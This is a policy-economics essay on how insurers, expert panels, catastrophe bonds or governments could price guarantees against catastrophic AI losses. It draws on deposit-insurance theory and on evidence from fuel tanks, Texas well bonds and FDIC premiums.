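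A group of participants could still collude by agreeing to choose one answer while predicting that few people would choose it, which would make the answer look surprisingly common. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion, pay modest rewards to whistleblowers and give independent experts a large majority on the panel. He would also forbid participants to poll experts just before the survey. The scoring rule depends on each person using private knowledge to predict the others' answers, and a fresh poll would give them all the same prediction whatever they believed.

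Even an honest panel might set a fee that gives developers little reason to take more care. In Trout's sample question, the panel estimates how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. The estimate is the same for every developer that builds a model of that size, so the fee would still depend only on size, though the rate would be better informed. One developer's precautions would lower the fee only if they made the panel more optimistic about all such developers. Trout also mentions an individualised fee. The panel could estimate the risk for each developer, but its members would then need to know what each developer does, and somebody would have to inspect the developers.

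Trout would use the fees to support safety research through quadratic financing, a rule for matching private contributions. In its standard form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would therefore receive $25 million if five developers gave $1 million each, but only $5 million if one developer gave the full $5 million. This favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund. It also gives a developer a reason to pose as several donors, so the rule needs safeguards against fraud.

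The evidence for both mechanisms is thin. Trout cites a 2013 study of the truth serum, from a marketing journal, and a 2022 paper on quadratic funding. He says their results fit the theory but more tests are needed. In a 2026 notice seeking research fellows, he still calls forecasting AI catastrophes well enough to price them "the critical challenge to making a good backstop". One project offered in the notice would compare pricing the risk with the simpler alternative of mandating security measures.

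### Charging what investors demand

Investors might judge the risk better than a panel if they stood to lose money on it, as they do with a catastrophe bond. The borrower, usually an insurer or reinsurer, pays investors a high rate of interest, and the investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest, known as the coupon. After a defined catastrophe, the investors' money would pay for the damage. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

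The bond's coupon would have two parts, a base rate and a surcharge for the developer's safety practices. Investors would influence the base rate, but the surcharge would come from a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating based on audits and evaluations. The index would therefore account for most of the difference in premium between safer and riskier developers, and developers could game it in the same ways as any other audit. Investors could still add their own information if each developer sold a separate bond and investors demanded a higher coupon from the developers they trusted least.

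The article considers three kinds of trigger:

- Damages awarded by a court. These measure liability accurately, but victims and investors may wait years for a judgment.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. This pays quickly, but somebody has to define in advance an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- Total AI-related losses across the industry. This avoids disputes about which developer was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's failure over all of them and so weakens each one's reason to be careful.

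Reti and Weil suggest a mixed trigger, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. They also think surcharges based on the index could restore some of the incentive that an industry-wide trigger removes.

Their figures imply that a developer's premium would change sharply with its risk, but that the amount of cover would be small. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is that 2% plus four to six times as much again. If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the 10% coupon, one developer's $10 million would buy $100 million of cover. If that developer then halved its risk and the multiple stayed the same, its coupon would fall by $5 million, although the investors' expected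 loss would fall by only $1 million.

But a developer can't save more than it pays for the bond, so the bond gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million a year on reducing risk. According to the article, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Reti and Weil say that regulation, wider participation and growing confidence among investors could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years. Even at that size, the bonds would provide little information about the largest disasters, because an investor who loses everything at $5 billion in damage loses the same amount whether the damage stops at $10 billion or $500 billion.

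An AI catastrophe would probably also lower AI companies' share prices. Hurricanes don't usually do this, which is why investors like hurricane bonds. Buyers of AI bonds would lose money just when their other investments were falling, so they would want a higher coupon, however careful the developer was. According to the article, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That last inference is weak, since investors might stay away because of the link with share prices or because they distrusted the trigger.

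### Estimating the size of the loss

A guarantor that charges for expected losses needs to know how large a loss would be as well as how likely it is. Insurers already estimate the size of losses from terrorism. Each year, the US Treasury publishes an attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists destroy data centres in Virginia with a hijacked cargo plane and attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. The insurers estimate the total loss and divide it between themselves and the government.

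The exercise covers most of the market. Since 2017, insurers with at least $10 million of premiums in the relevant lines have had to take part, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that more than 700 took part in 2017. By comparison, 57 underwriting firms joined the 2023 scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The whole federal terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

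Carpenter and colleagues want the government to start a similar exercise for AI. They accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, which would make it harder to estimate than a bomb in one city. But they argue that insurers already know much of what they need, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease does many of the same kinds of damage whether or not AI helped to cause it.

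This method estimates a loss but not a probability or a premium, and nothing a developer does would change the result. An agency could make it useful for pricing by asking insurers to estimate the loss from the same scenario with and without a precaution. Suppose insurers estimate the covered loss at $450 billion if a faulty model runs for a week, and at $150 billion if the developer can shut it down within an hour. At a yearly probability of 0.02%, the shutdown system would reduce the premium by $60 million.

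Guarding against a disaster that the scenarios left out would not lower a developer's premium. The developer might also lobby for scenarios that its existing safeguards handle well.

### When the developer knows more than the guarantor

A developer usually knows more about its own risks than any auditor, expert or investor. Economists have studied the same problem in deposit insurance, where a bank knows more about its loans than the insurer that protects its depositors. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, consider an insurer that offers banks different premiums depending on the capital they report. They show that in a competitive, deregulated market no such scheme can both charge banks fairly for their risks and give them no reason to lie, unless it subsidises deposits. The only exception to this result is when the insurer is less averse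 to risk than anyone else in the economy.

The argument is roughly that getting developers to report their risk honestly costs money. Suppose one developer has an expected covered loss of $90 million a year, another has $900 million, and the guarantor can't tell which is which. If it charges each one the expected loss it reports, the riskier developer will report $90 million and save $810 million a year. To get honest reports, the guarantor has to make honesty at least as attractive as lying. Firms in a fully competitive market have no spare profit to cover that cost, so somebody has to subsidise them.

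This result doesn't rule out a risk-based premium for AI. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and a government can make them take part. A subsidy needn't make developers less careful, since a fixed discount doesn't change how much the premium rises with risk. But the subsidy in the theorem is tied to deposits, and its equivalent for AI might grow with the number or size of the models a developer trains, which would encourage more of the risky activity.

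Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, reply that fair pricing becomes possible once private banks have an economic reason to manage deposits. They still advise against it, finding that the best premiums are never exactly fair when the insurer can't tell good risks from bad ones. Those premiums have to balance the cost of hidden information against the cost of "unfair competition" between banks.

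A later reply, *Fairly priced deposit insurance under adverse selection* (2003), describes how an insurer can charge fair premiums by offering different amounts of cover, with risky banks taking full cover and safe banks accepting partial cover. A guarantor could similarly offer AI developers a lower premium for a higher retention. Suppose one developer has a yearly risk of 0.02% and another 0.2%. Raising the retention from $20 billion to $50 billion adds $6 million a year to the first developer's expected losses and $60 million to the second's. If the guarantor offers $30 million off the annual premium in return, only the safer developer should accept.

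This works only up to the value of a developer's assets. A developer with $50 billion, however risky, would accept a $100 billion retention for almost any discount, because it could never pay the second $50 billion.

A premium also has to influence what a developer does after it has signed up. If a guarantor correctly predicts that a developer will cut corners and charges it accordingly, the premium is fair, but the developer has no reason to stop, since it would owe the same amount either way. *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy* (Craine, 1995) argues that fair pricing ends the transfer of wealth from the insurer but leaves banks with an incentive to take risks. Craine proposes opening deposit insurance to institutions that hold publicly traded assets, which an insurer can monitor, and shows that these institutions would take over the insured accounts. A comparable rule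 for AI might restrict a guarantee to models that inspectors can examine.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, consider four imaginary banks that each pay a fair premium for the investments they have chosen. Two of the four could increase the value of their shares by switching to riskier investments after the insurer had set the premium. A developer could likewise pass an audit in January and give its AI agents much wider permissions in March. Kupiec and O'Brien conclude that a regulator would need to know as much as an insider to set the right premium for each bank.

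Prescott (2002), in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?*, therefore argues that risk-based premiums are not enough, contrary to the common view. He would add supervisory examinations and payments that depend on results. Examinations reveal some of a firm's hidden choices. Payments that depend on results can reward careful choices even when they stay hidden, because a careful firm expects better results.

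But a catastrophe may leave a developer unable to pay. Marshall and Prescott (2002), in *State-Contingent Bank Regulation With Unobserved Action and Unobserved Characteristics*, find the same problem with banks. The best time to fine a reckless bank would be after terrible results, but by then it has no money left. In their model, the regulator instead fines low-quality banks for unusually high returns, because such returns suggest that a bank has been gambling.

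The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that point to an uninsurable risk. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that suitable accidents may be hard to find, and that developers might decide a strong legal team is a better investment than safety. Charging for small accidents would also give developers a reason to hide them.

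### The dispute over pricing frontier AI

In August 2025, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Their argument, as Trout describes it, draws on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to price an individual company's risk because the technology changes so fast that past losses are a poor guide. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI premiums to depend mainly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products.

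Trout gives the most detailed reply. He works for the AI insurer AIUC and so has an interest in the answer, though he says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. He accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be very hard, but says a government agency would struggle too because most of the expertise is inside the developers. He thinks an industry mutual could draw on that expertise.

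He concedes part of the case in his other two arguments, which are reasonable but don't show that a premium can reward a developer for care beyond what the insurer already requires. One is that insurers can impose a safety rule when they can't price a precaution, as cyber insurers do when they refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The other is that premiums based only on size and sector still act as a charge on activity, which can discourage developers from doing too much too fast.

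Trout also reviews how well insurers have priced catastrophes. He concludes that they do well with dangers they know about, even when the odds are very uncertain, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of.

Trout counts cyber insurance as a success. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, so they charged enough in total. They may have charged too much, since Trout takes a figure below 40% as a sign of overpricing. Policies also excluded or capped many catastrophic losses. As Trout says, we can learn little from the totals about whether insurers charged riskier customers more.

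Nuclear insurance is better evidence. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in every 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer. Some of the difference may be caution, because insurers add a margin to their expected losses. These estimates are also for the average reactor. Only the Engineering Rating Factor shows insurers distinguishing between plants, and a power station changes much more slowly than a frontier model.

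Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to price a catastrophic risk. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns.

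This record supports Trout more on the level of premiums than on how premiums would vary with risk. Insurers may well learn to collect enough money to cover the AI disasters they can imagine. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubt about individual developers remains, because the cyber insurance evidence doesn't address it and the reactor evidence may not apply to AI.

### Ranking precautions

A guarantor's ranking of precautions affects safety spending more than its estimate of the total risk does. Suppose a developer can adopt three measures that each cost $10 million a year. The guarantor offers a premium discount for each one, and assume for simplicity that the developer considers only these discounts when deciding which measures to adopt.

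| Measure | True fall in expected covered loss | Discount: right ranking, wrong total | Discount: wrong ranking, right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown system | $50m | $30m | $5m |
| Independent testing | $20m | $12m | $20m |
| Published safety report | $5m | $3m | $50m |

With the right ranking, the developer buys the shutdown system and the testing, which together cost $20 million and prevent $70 million of expected losses, even though every discount is 40% too small. With the wrong ranking, the developer buys the testing and the report, which also cost $20 million but prevent only $25 million of expected losses, even though the discounts add up to the correct $75 million.

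The discounts must still be large enough to cover the cost of the good measures. If they were set at a tenth of the true values, the shutdown system would earn a discount of only $5 million, and the developer would adopt none of the measures.

A guarantor can learn something about how safeguards rank in effectiveness without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. For example, it could pay red-teamers to attack the same model with and without each safeguard, and give the largest discounts to the safeguards that stopped the most harmful attacks. The results would cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and would be less informative about failures that appear once millions of copies of a model are running.

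## What happened when charges did and did not follow risk

In the early 1990s, Michigan and Illinois gave gas stations almost identical guarantees against fuel leaks, both for a flat price. In 1995, Michigan closed its fund and left the stations to private insurers, who charged by risk. Illinois kept its fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares what happened next in the two states. It is the closest real-world test of how tying premiums to risk affects safety, although Michigan's switch to private insurers changed more than the pricing.

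### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak. Owners could buy at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. State funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's age or material, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Illinois and Michigan. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan, facing public opposition to a higher tax, closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

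The private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old (2004 prices). Yin and colleagues calculate that at such prices, replacing a station's three 25-year-old tanks a year early would cut the premium by about $3,300 and cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest. Under the state fund, the owner would bear the same cost and save nothing on the fee.

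The table shows how many sites per 100 reported a leak in an average year. It includes closed sites, so the rates fell partly because stations closed.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, risk-based premium | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

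Leaks fell by 3.95 per 100 sites in Michigan and by 2.42 in Illinois. The difference is 23% of Michigan's original rate, or about 400 leaks a year across its roughly 26,000 sites. At $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs over eight years.

That estimate assumes that without the reform, Michigan's leaks would have fallen by the same number per 100 sites as in Illinois. But Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more to gain from a federal requirement to protect all old tanks against corrosion by December 1998. If Michigan's leaks would instead have fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, its rate without the reform would have reached 3.50 per 100 sites. The reform then prevented 0.94 leaks per 100 sites, or about 240 a year. This is still a large effect, but about 14% of the original rate instead of 23%.

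The study's margins of error are small, but they allow only for mistakes in recording leaks, not for other changes in Michigan after 1995 that might have reduced leaks there. Evidence from more states would help, and nine had closed their funds to new claims by 2007. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue that insurance can work where fines fail because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy. The economist Judson Boomhower reports in his dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), that the three found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private cover, but he cautions that their data were too aggregated to show how individual firms responded.

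Owners might also have hidden leaks, since Zurich raised an owner's premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day. Both states inspected 30% to 40% of sites each year, and regulators checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

### How the leaks fell

Between 1990 and 2003, the share of stations still open fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so Michigan didn't reduce its leaks by closing more stations than Illinois did.

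The two states differed in which stations closed. The Michigan stations that later closed had 18 leaks a year per 100 sites while they were open, compared with 10 for those in Illinois. This difference accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement. A risk-based premium would produce this pattern because it makes a station with old tanks more expensive to run than one with new tanks.

The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leaks fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 sites in Michigan, but only from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Nobody had collected records of what equipment these stations bought or how well they maintained it, so Yin and colleagues look at the number and age of their tanks instead. The average number of tanks per station fell from 3.6 to 3.1 in Michigan and stayed at 2.9 in Illinois. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed at 1.0 per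 station in Michigan and rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in Illinois.

The tank counts are weaker evidence than the leak rates for the effect of tying charges to risk, because a high flat charge per tank would also have given stations a reason to remove tanks they barely used.

### What else changed in Michigan

Several other things changed along with the slope:

- **The level of the charge.** A typical station's insurance costs rose by $1,000 to $3,000 a year.
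- **The source of the money.** Insurers paid for leaks out of premiums, where the state had paid mostly out of fuel tax.
- **The retention.** Private policies usually left the owner to pay the first $5,000 or $10,000 of a claim. State funds may have set different amounts.
- **The power to refuse.** In 1997, one insurer declined to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975 at any price. Insurers also offered discounts to owners who hired particular firms to detect leaks and maintain tanks.

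Higher overall charges probably don't explain much, because stations closed at the same rate in both states. The effect of the power to refuse coverage is harder to separate from the effect of charging more for higher risk. State funds nominally required owners to meet technical standards, but an EPA official told the researchers that administrators didn't always enforce them. Owners and legislators saw cleanup money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the pollution in the ground.

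Public money may have weakened care even though, in the simple model, a dollar of tax affects the owner the same way as a dollar of premium. A private insurer that refuses a bad risk loses only a customer, while a state that refuses to pay still has a polluted water supply. An AI guarantor that had promised to compensate victims whatever the developer had done would be in the same position as the state.

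The Michigan study compares flat fees and public money with risk-based premiums and private money, so it doesn't separate the effect of pricing from the effect of funding. Yin and colleagues know of no state fund that raised an owner's fee after a leak. Washington State comes close to combining risk-based premiums with public money, because it sells cheap reinsurance to private tank insurers, who must pass the discount on to station owners. Yin and colleagues suggest studying whether this arrangement prevents leaks as well as the private market does, but they don't test it.

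### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Oil well operators are supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, because an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. Small operators often went out of business instead and left the state to pay. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to have a bond.

An operator that posts a $25,000 bond in its own cash gets the money back if it plugs its wells and loses it if it doesn't. The bond therefore raises the operator's own stake in plugging the wells, unlike a premium, which the operator doesn't get back either way.

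In practice, Texas combined the two. According to Boomhower's dissertation, 97% of operators with bonds bought them from a surety company, which promises to pay the state and then seeks repayment from the operator. Operators typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but those with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay more than 10% to 15% and have to provide collateral. A $25,000 bond, which covered up to ten wells, therefore cost a safe operator $250 to $625 a year and a risky one more than $2,500. Before the law, most operators had avoided bonds by paying a $100 "Good Guy Fee", available to those with a clean record for four years.

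Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, uses the law's staggered start as a natural experiment. Each operator had to get a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended on when it had first applied. So for a year from March 2002, he could compare operators that already needed bonds with similar ones that didn't yet.

Many small operators left the industry when the law took effect. That year, 14.9% of all operators left, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The exit rate was 28.3% among the smallest fifth of operators and 7.1% among the largest fifth, whose rate had barely changed from the year before. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement.

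Pollution fell too. The number of wells that departing operators abandoned without plugging dropped from about 16 a month to 3. Violations of water-protection rules, weighted by the number of leases an operator ran, fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

The evidence on which operators left is stronger than the evidence on pollution. The staggered renewal dates help identify the effect on departures and output, but the pollution figures mainly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower also compares Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change. In that comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrinks to 51%, while the fall in the share of departing operators that abandoned wells hardly changes. Texas regulators made eight other rule changes in 2001 and 2002, but most were procedural and seem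 unlikely to have reduced pollution.

The improvement came partly from a change in which firms were drilling, as well as from better care by the operators that stayed. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers with the worst records left the market, and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules. This could happen even if sureties knew nothing about an operator's precautions, because their fees would still drive out some firms, as Boomhower points out.

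Ownership can also pass to firms less able to cover the risk. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A bond or premium tied to the original owner would not account for this risk. A guarantor of AI losses would have to decide what happens when a developer sells or licenses a model to a poorer company.

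The Texas bonds changed behaviour although they were small. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that in 11 of the 13 states compared, the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. A bond that covers only part of the cost can still matter a lot to a firm that would otherwise have almost nothing to lose, but it matters much less to a large oil company, which already has enough assets to pay for its wells.

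### Why flat-priced deposit insurance rewards risk

Banks can change their risk faster than gas stations can replace their tanks. In *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977), the economist Robert Merton showed that a deposit guarantee works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a bank's assets fall below what it owes depositors, the owners can in effect sell the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits.

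Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes depositors $95 million, ignoring interest. It can choose between two investments, each with two equally likely results.

| Investment | Value of assets afterwards | Owners' average share | Insurer's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $102m or $98m | $5m | $0 |
| Risky | $120m or $80m | $12.5m | $7.5m |

Both investments are worth $100 million on average. The owners gain $7.5 million by choosing the risky one, which is what the insurer expects to lose. The owners keep that gain under a flat premium, but would lose it if the premium rose by $7.5 million or a rule prohibited the risky investment.

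Merton's formula extends this to assets that can take any value. The guarantee is worth

G = D × N(h₂) − V × N(h₁),

where h₁ = [ln(D/V) − σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T) and h₂ = h₁ + σ√T. Here V is the value of the bank's assets, D is the present value of the deposits and T is the length of the guarantee in years. The volatility σ measures how much the assets' value tends to vary in a year, and N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number.

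For the same bank, with $100 million in assets and $95 million in guaranteed debt, a one-year guarantee is worth $0.39 million if the assets' volatility is 5% and almost five times as much, $1.89 million, if it is 10%. Under the formula, the guarantee is worth less when the owners have more of their own money in the bank to absorb losses first.

The formula values the incentive to take risk but doesn't predict how many banks will act on it. Federal deposit insurance had a flat price from the 1930s, yet bank failures remained rare until the 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that a bank licence used to be valuable because the law limited competition, and owners would lose it if the bank failed. As competition reduced the value of a licence, owners had less reason to be cautious. Keeley found that banks with more market power held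 more capital and had a lower risk of default.

Evidence from flat-priced schemes generally fits Merton's account, but selection makes some of it hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues cite a 1995 study by David Wheelock and Paul Wilson, which found that banks insured under a Kansas state scheme were more likely to fail than uninsured ones. Insurance may have made those banks take more risk, or riskier banks may have been keener to join. Richard Grossman's *Deposit Insurance, Regulation, and Moral Hazard in the Thrift Industry* (1992) follows savings institutions in the 1930s and finds that newly insured ones gradually moved into riskier lending. That gradual shift makes selection less likely to explain the whole difference.

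### How a full fund made deposit insurance free

In 1967, the economist Allan Meltzer suggested tying a bank's deposit insurance premium to its risk. Congress required this in 1991, after a wave of bank failures drained the insurance fund. In 1993, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, began sorting banks into nine groups by their capital and supervisory ratings.

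The bank fund reached its legal target of 1.25% of insured deposits in 1995, and the FDIC cut its rates. In 1996, Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, soundly run banks while the fund stayed at or above the target. More than nine in ten banks then paid nothing until the end of 2006.

| Period | Safest group | Next group | Riskiest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to early 1995 | 23 cents | 26 cents | 31 cents |
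| 1996 to 2006 | 0 cents | 3 cents | 27 cents |
| 2007 | 5 to 7 cents | 10 cents | 43 cents |

The rates are annual charges per $100 of deposits. They show that the rule had different effects on care and on activity.

For a bank in the safest group, the penalty for slipping into the next one was 3 cents per $100 of deposits both before and after the change, or $300,000 a year on $1 billion of deposits. Even before 1996, a very cautious bank in the safest group paid the same rate as one that barely qualified. But once the law set that rate at zero, under a rule about how much money the fund should hold, the FDIC could no longer charge the less cautious banks in the group more, and the group included most of the country's banks.

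The level of charges changed much more. In 1993, a bank in the safest group paid $2.3 million a year for each additional $1 billion of deposits, but from 1996 it paid nothing. The fund's obligations grew with no matching income, as new banks got insurance without contributing to the fund and large brokerage firms moved billions of dollars of their customers' cash into insured accounts at banks they owned.

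Tying the price to the fund's size also meant that banks paid least in good years, when some were making the loans that would later fail. Congress changed the rule, and from 2007 the FDIC could charge even the safest banks, but the fund still entered the crisis after a decade of little income. After bank failures in 2008 and 2009 emptied the fund, the FDIC raised its rates and imposed a special charge, just as many banks were short of money.

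An industry pool for AI could easily repeat this mistake. If its members agreed to stop paying premiums once it held $30 billion, safer members would no longer pay less than riskier ones, even though the yearly risk of a catastrophe might be as high as before. The pool could instead keep charging premiums based on risk and return the surplus in fixed sums that didn't depend on a member's safety or size.

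### Bank risk after 1993

Far fewer American banks failed in the later 1990s than around 1990, but risk-based premiums probably explain little of the decline. The 1991 law also required regulators to intervene early in banks that were short of capital. New international capital standards took effect at about the same time, and the economy recovered.

The differences in premium were also small compared with the value of the guarantee. In the example above, raising volatility from 5% to 10% adds about $1.50 to the value of the guarantee for every $100 of deposits. In 1993, even if that change had moved a bank from the safest group to the riskiest, its premium would have risen by only 8 cents per $100. The owners would have kept about 95% of what they gained from the extra risk.

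In *Effectiveness of Capital Regulation at U.S. Commercial Banks* (2000), Armen Hovakimian and Edward Kane found that capital rules had not stopped large banks from shifting risk onto the deposit insurer between 1985 and 1994. Only two of those years had risk-based premiums, so the study is better evidence about the flat-priced years and capital rules than about the new premiums. The clearest evidence for a steeper slope remains the mixed response of banks in *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard*.

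### What carries over to frontier AI

Insurers can learn which fuel tanks leak because so many do. The EPA counted about 6,300 new leaks a year nationwide. The records show that old steel tanks are the main source, and an insurer can check a tank's age and material before setting the premium. Small and disastrous leaks also tend to have the same cause, corrosion, so small leaks help predict disastrous ones. It is much less clear that the AI incidents recorded so far have the same causes as a $500 billion catastrophe would.

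Leaks were also frequent enough to show whether Michigan's reform had worked. AI catastrophes would be too rare for a guarantor to check its premiums this way. The developer in the earlier example had a yearly risk of 0.2% under a flat premium and 0.02% under a full risk-based one. Over 50 years, it would have about a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe under the flat premium and a 99% chance under the risk-based one, so 50 years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the guarantor's premiums had reduced the risk.

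The Texas evidence suggests that firms respond most when their assets are small compared with the harm they could do. A leading AI developer is far richer than a small oil operator, but a catastrophe could cost many times what the developer owns, so in this respect it resembles the small operator more than a large one.

Part of the improvement in both Michigan and Texas came from the worst firms or sites dropping out. In Texas, larger companies that could pay for the damage took over much of the production. No AI company could pay for a $500 billion catastrophe, so moving frontier development to richer firms would leave most of the judgment-proof problem unsolved. A premium for frontier AI would have to reduce risk more by making the remaining developers more careful. In the Texas study, that effect is the hardest to separate from the others.

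## Guarantees paid for by taxpayers

Taxpayers may already be guaranteeing frontier AI developers against catastrophic losses, even though no law commits them to it. A developer that expects a government bailout after a disaster has a guarantee in practice and pays nothing for it. If the government doesn't sell developers a written guarantee, they will therefore often still have this unwritten one.

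### Why governments find it hard to refuse

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward C. Prescott illustrated the problem with the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government prefers that nobody live there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But people build houses there anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, the dams will be worth their cost and the government will build them.

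Before an AI disaster, a government would like developers to believe they will get no help, because that belief makes them careful. Once the disaster has happened, refusing help can't prevent it, and the victims need money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the government's implicit commitment to bail out critical sectors "cannot credibly be disavowed" in advance. It also reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Closing one of them would disrupt a large share of the businesses that use AI, so a government might rescue the developer as well as the victims.

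In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five frontier developers and if one failed, others would take its place. He was responding to a dispute about financing data centres. His argument is reasonable if one company runs out of money, but weaker if a catastrophe makes customers and lenders abandon all of them.

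Government help can also arrive quickly. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a law that offered airlines $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also set up a fund for victims and limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. A reckless AI developer might get less sympathy than the airlines, which were themselves victims of the attacks.

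### What developers expected beforehand

Government help that goes only to victims does not necessarily make a developer less careful, and neither does a guarantee that covers only losses beyond the developer's assets. The developer has less reason to be careful when the government also spares its owners some of the loss, for instance by limiting their liability. Trout calls this charity hazard and counts it among the distortions that exist before anyone buys insurance.

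The table continues the earlier example of a catastrophe that does $500 billion of harm. A rescue means the government pays everything and the owners lose nothing.

| What the developer expects | Stake | Safety spending | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee and no rescue | $50bn | $161m | 0.2% |
| No guarantee, 70% chance of a rescue | $15bn | $41m | 0.67% |
| Free guarantee, $20bn retention that the government enforces | $20bn | $69m | 0.5% |
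| Free guarantee, $20bn retention, 70% chance that the government waives it | $6bn | $0 | 1% |
| As above, plus a premium that reflects 20% of changes in risk | $102bn | $232m | 0.1% |

The free guarantee in the third row can raise or lower safety spending, depending on how likely developers had thought a rescue was. If they expected no help, it cuts spending from $161 million to $69 million. If they thought a rescue 70% likely, it raises spending from $41 million to $69 million, because they now know that they will lose $20 billion if a catastrophe happens. Spending stays the same if they had put the chance of a rescue at 60%. Nobody knows what odds developers assume, and developers have good reason not to disclose them.

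The improvement also depends on the government enforcing the retention. A government that can't refuse to rescue a developer that has no guarantee may be just as unable to collect $20 billion from one that does. If developers expect it to waive the retention as often as it would have rescued them without a guarantee, they spend nothing on safety.

A premium doesn't have this weakness, because the government collects it before the disaster, when there are no victims to help and no failing company to save. In the last row, developers still expect the government to waive the retention 70% of the time, yet a premium that reflects only a fifth of changes in risk brings their safety spending to $232 million. This is the best argument for replacing an unwritten guarantee with a written one whose premium falls when developers take more care.

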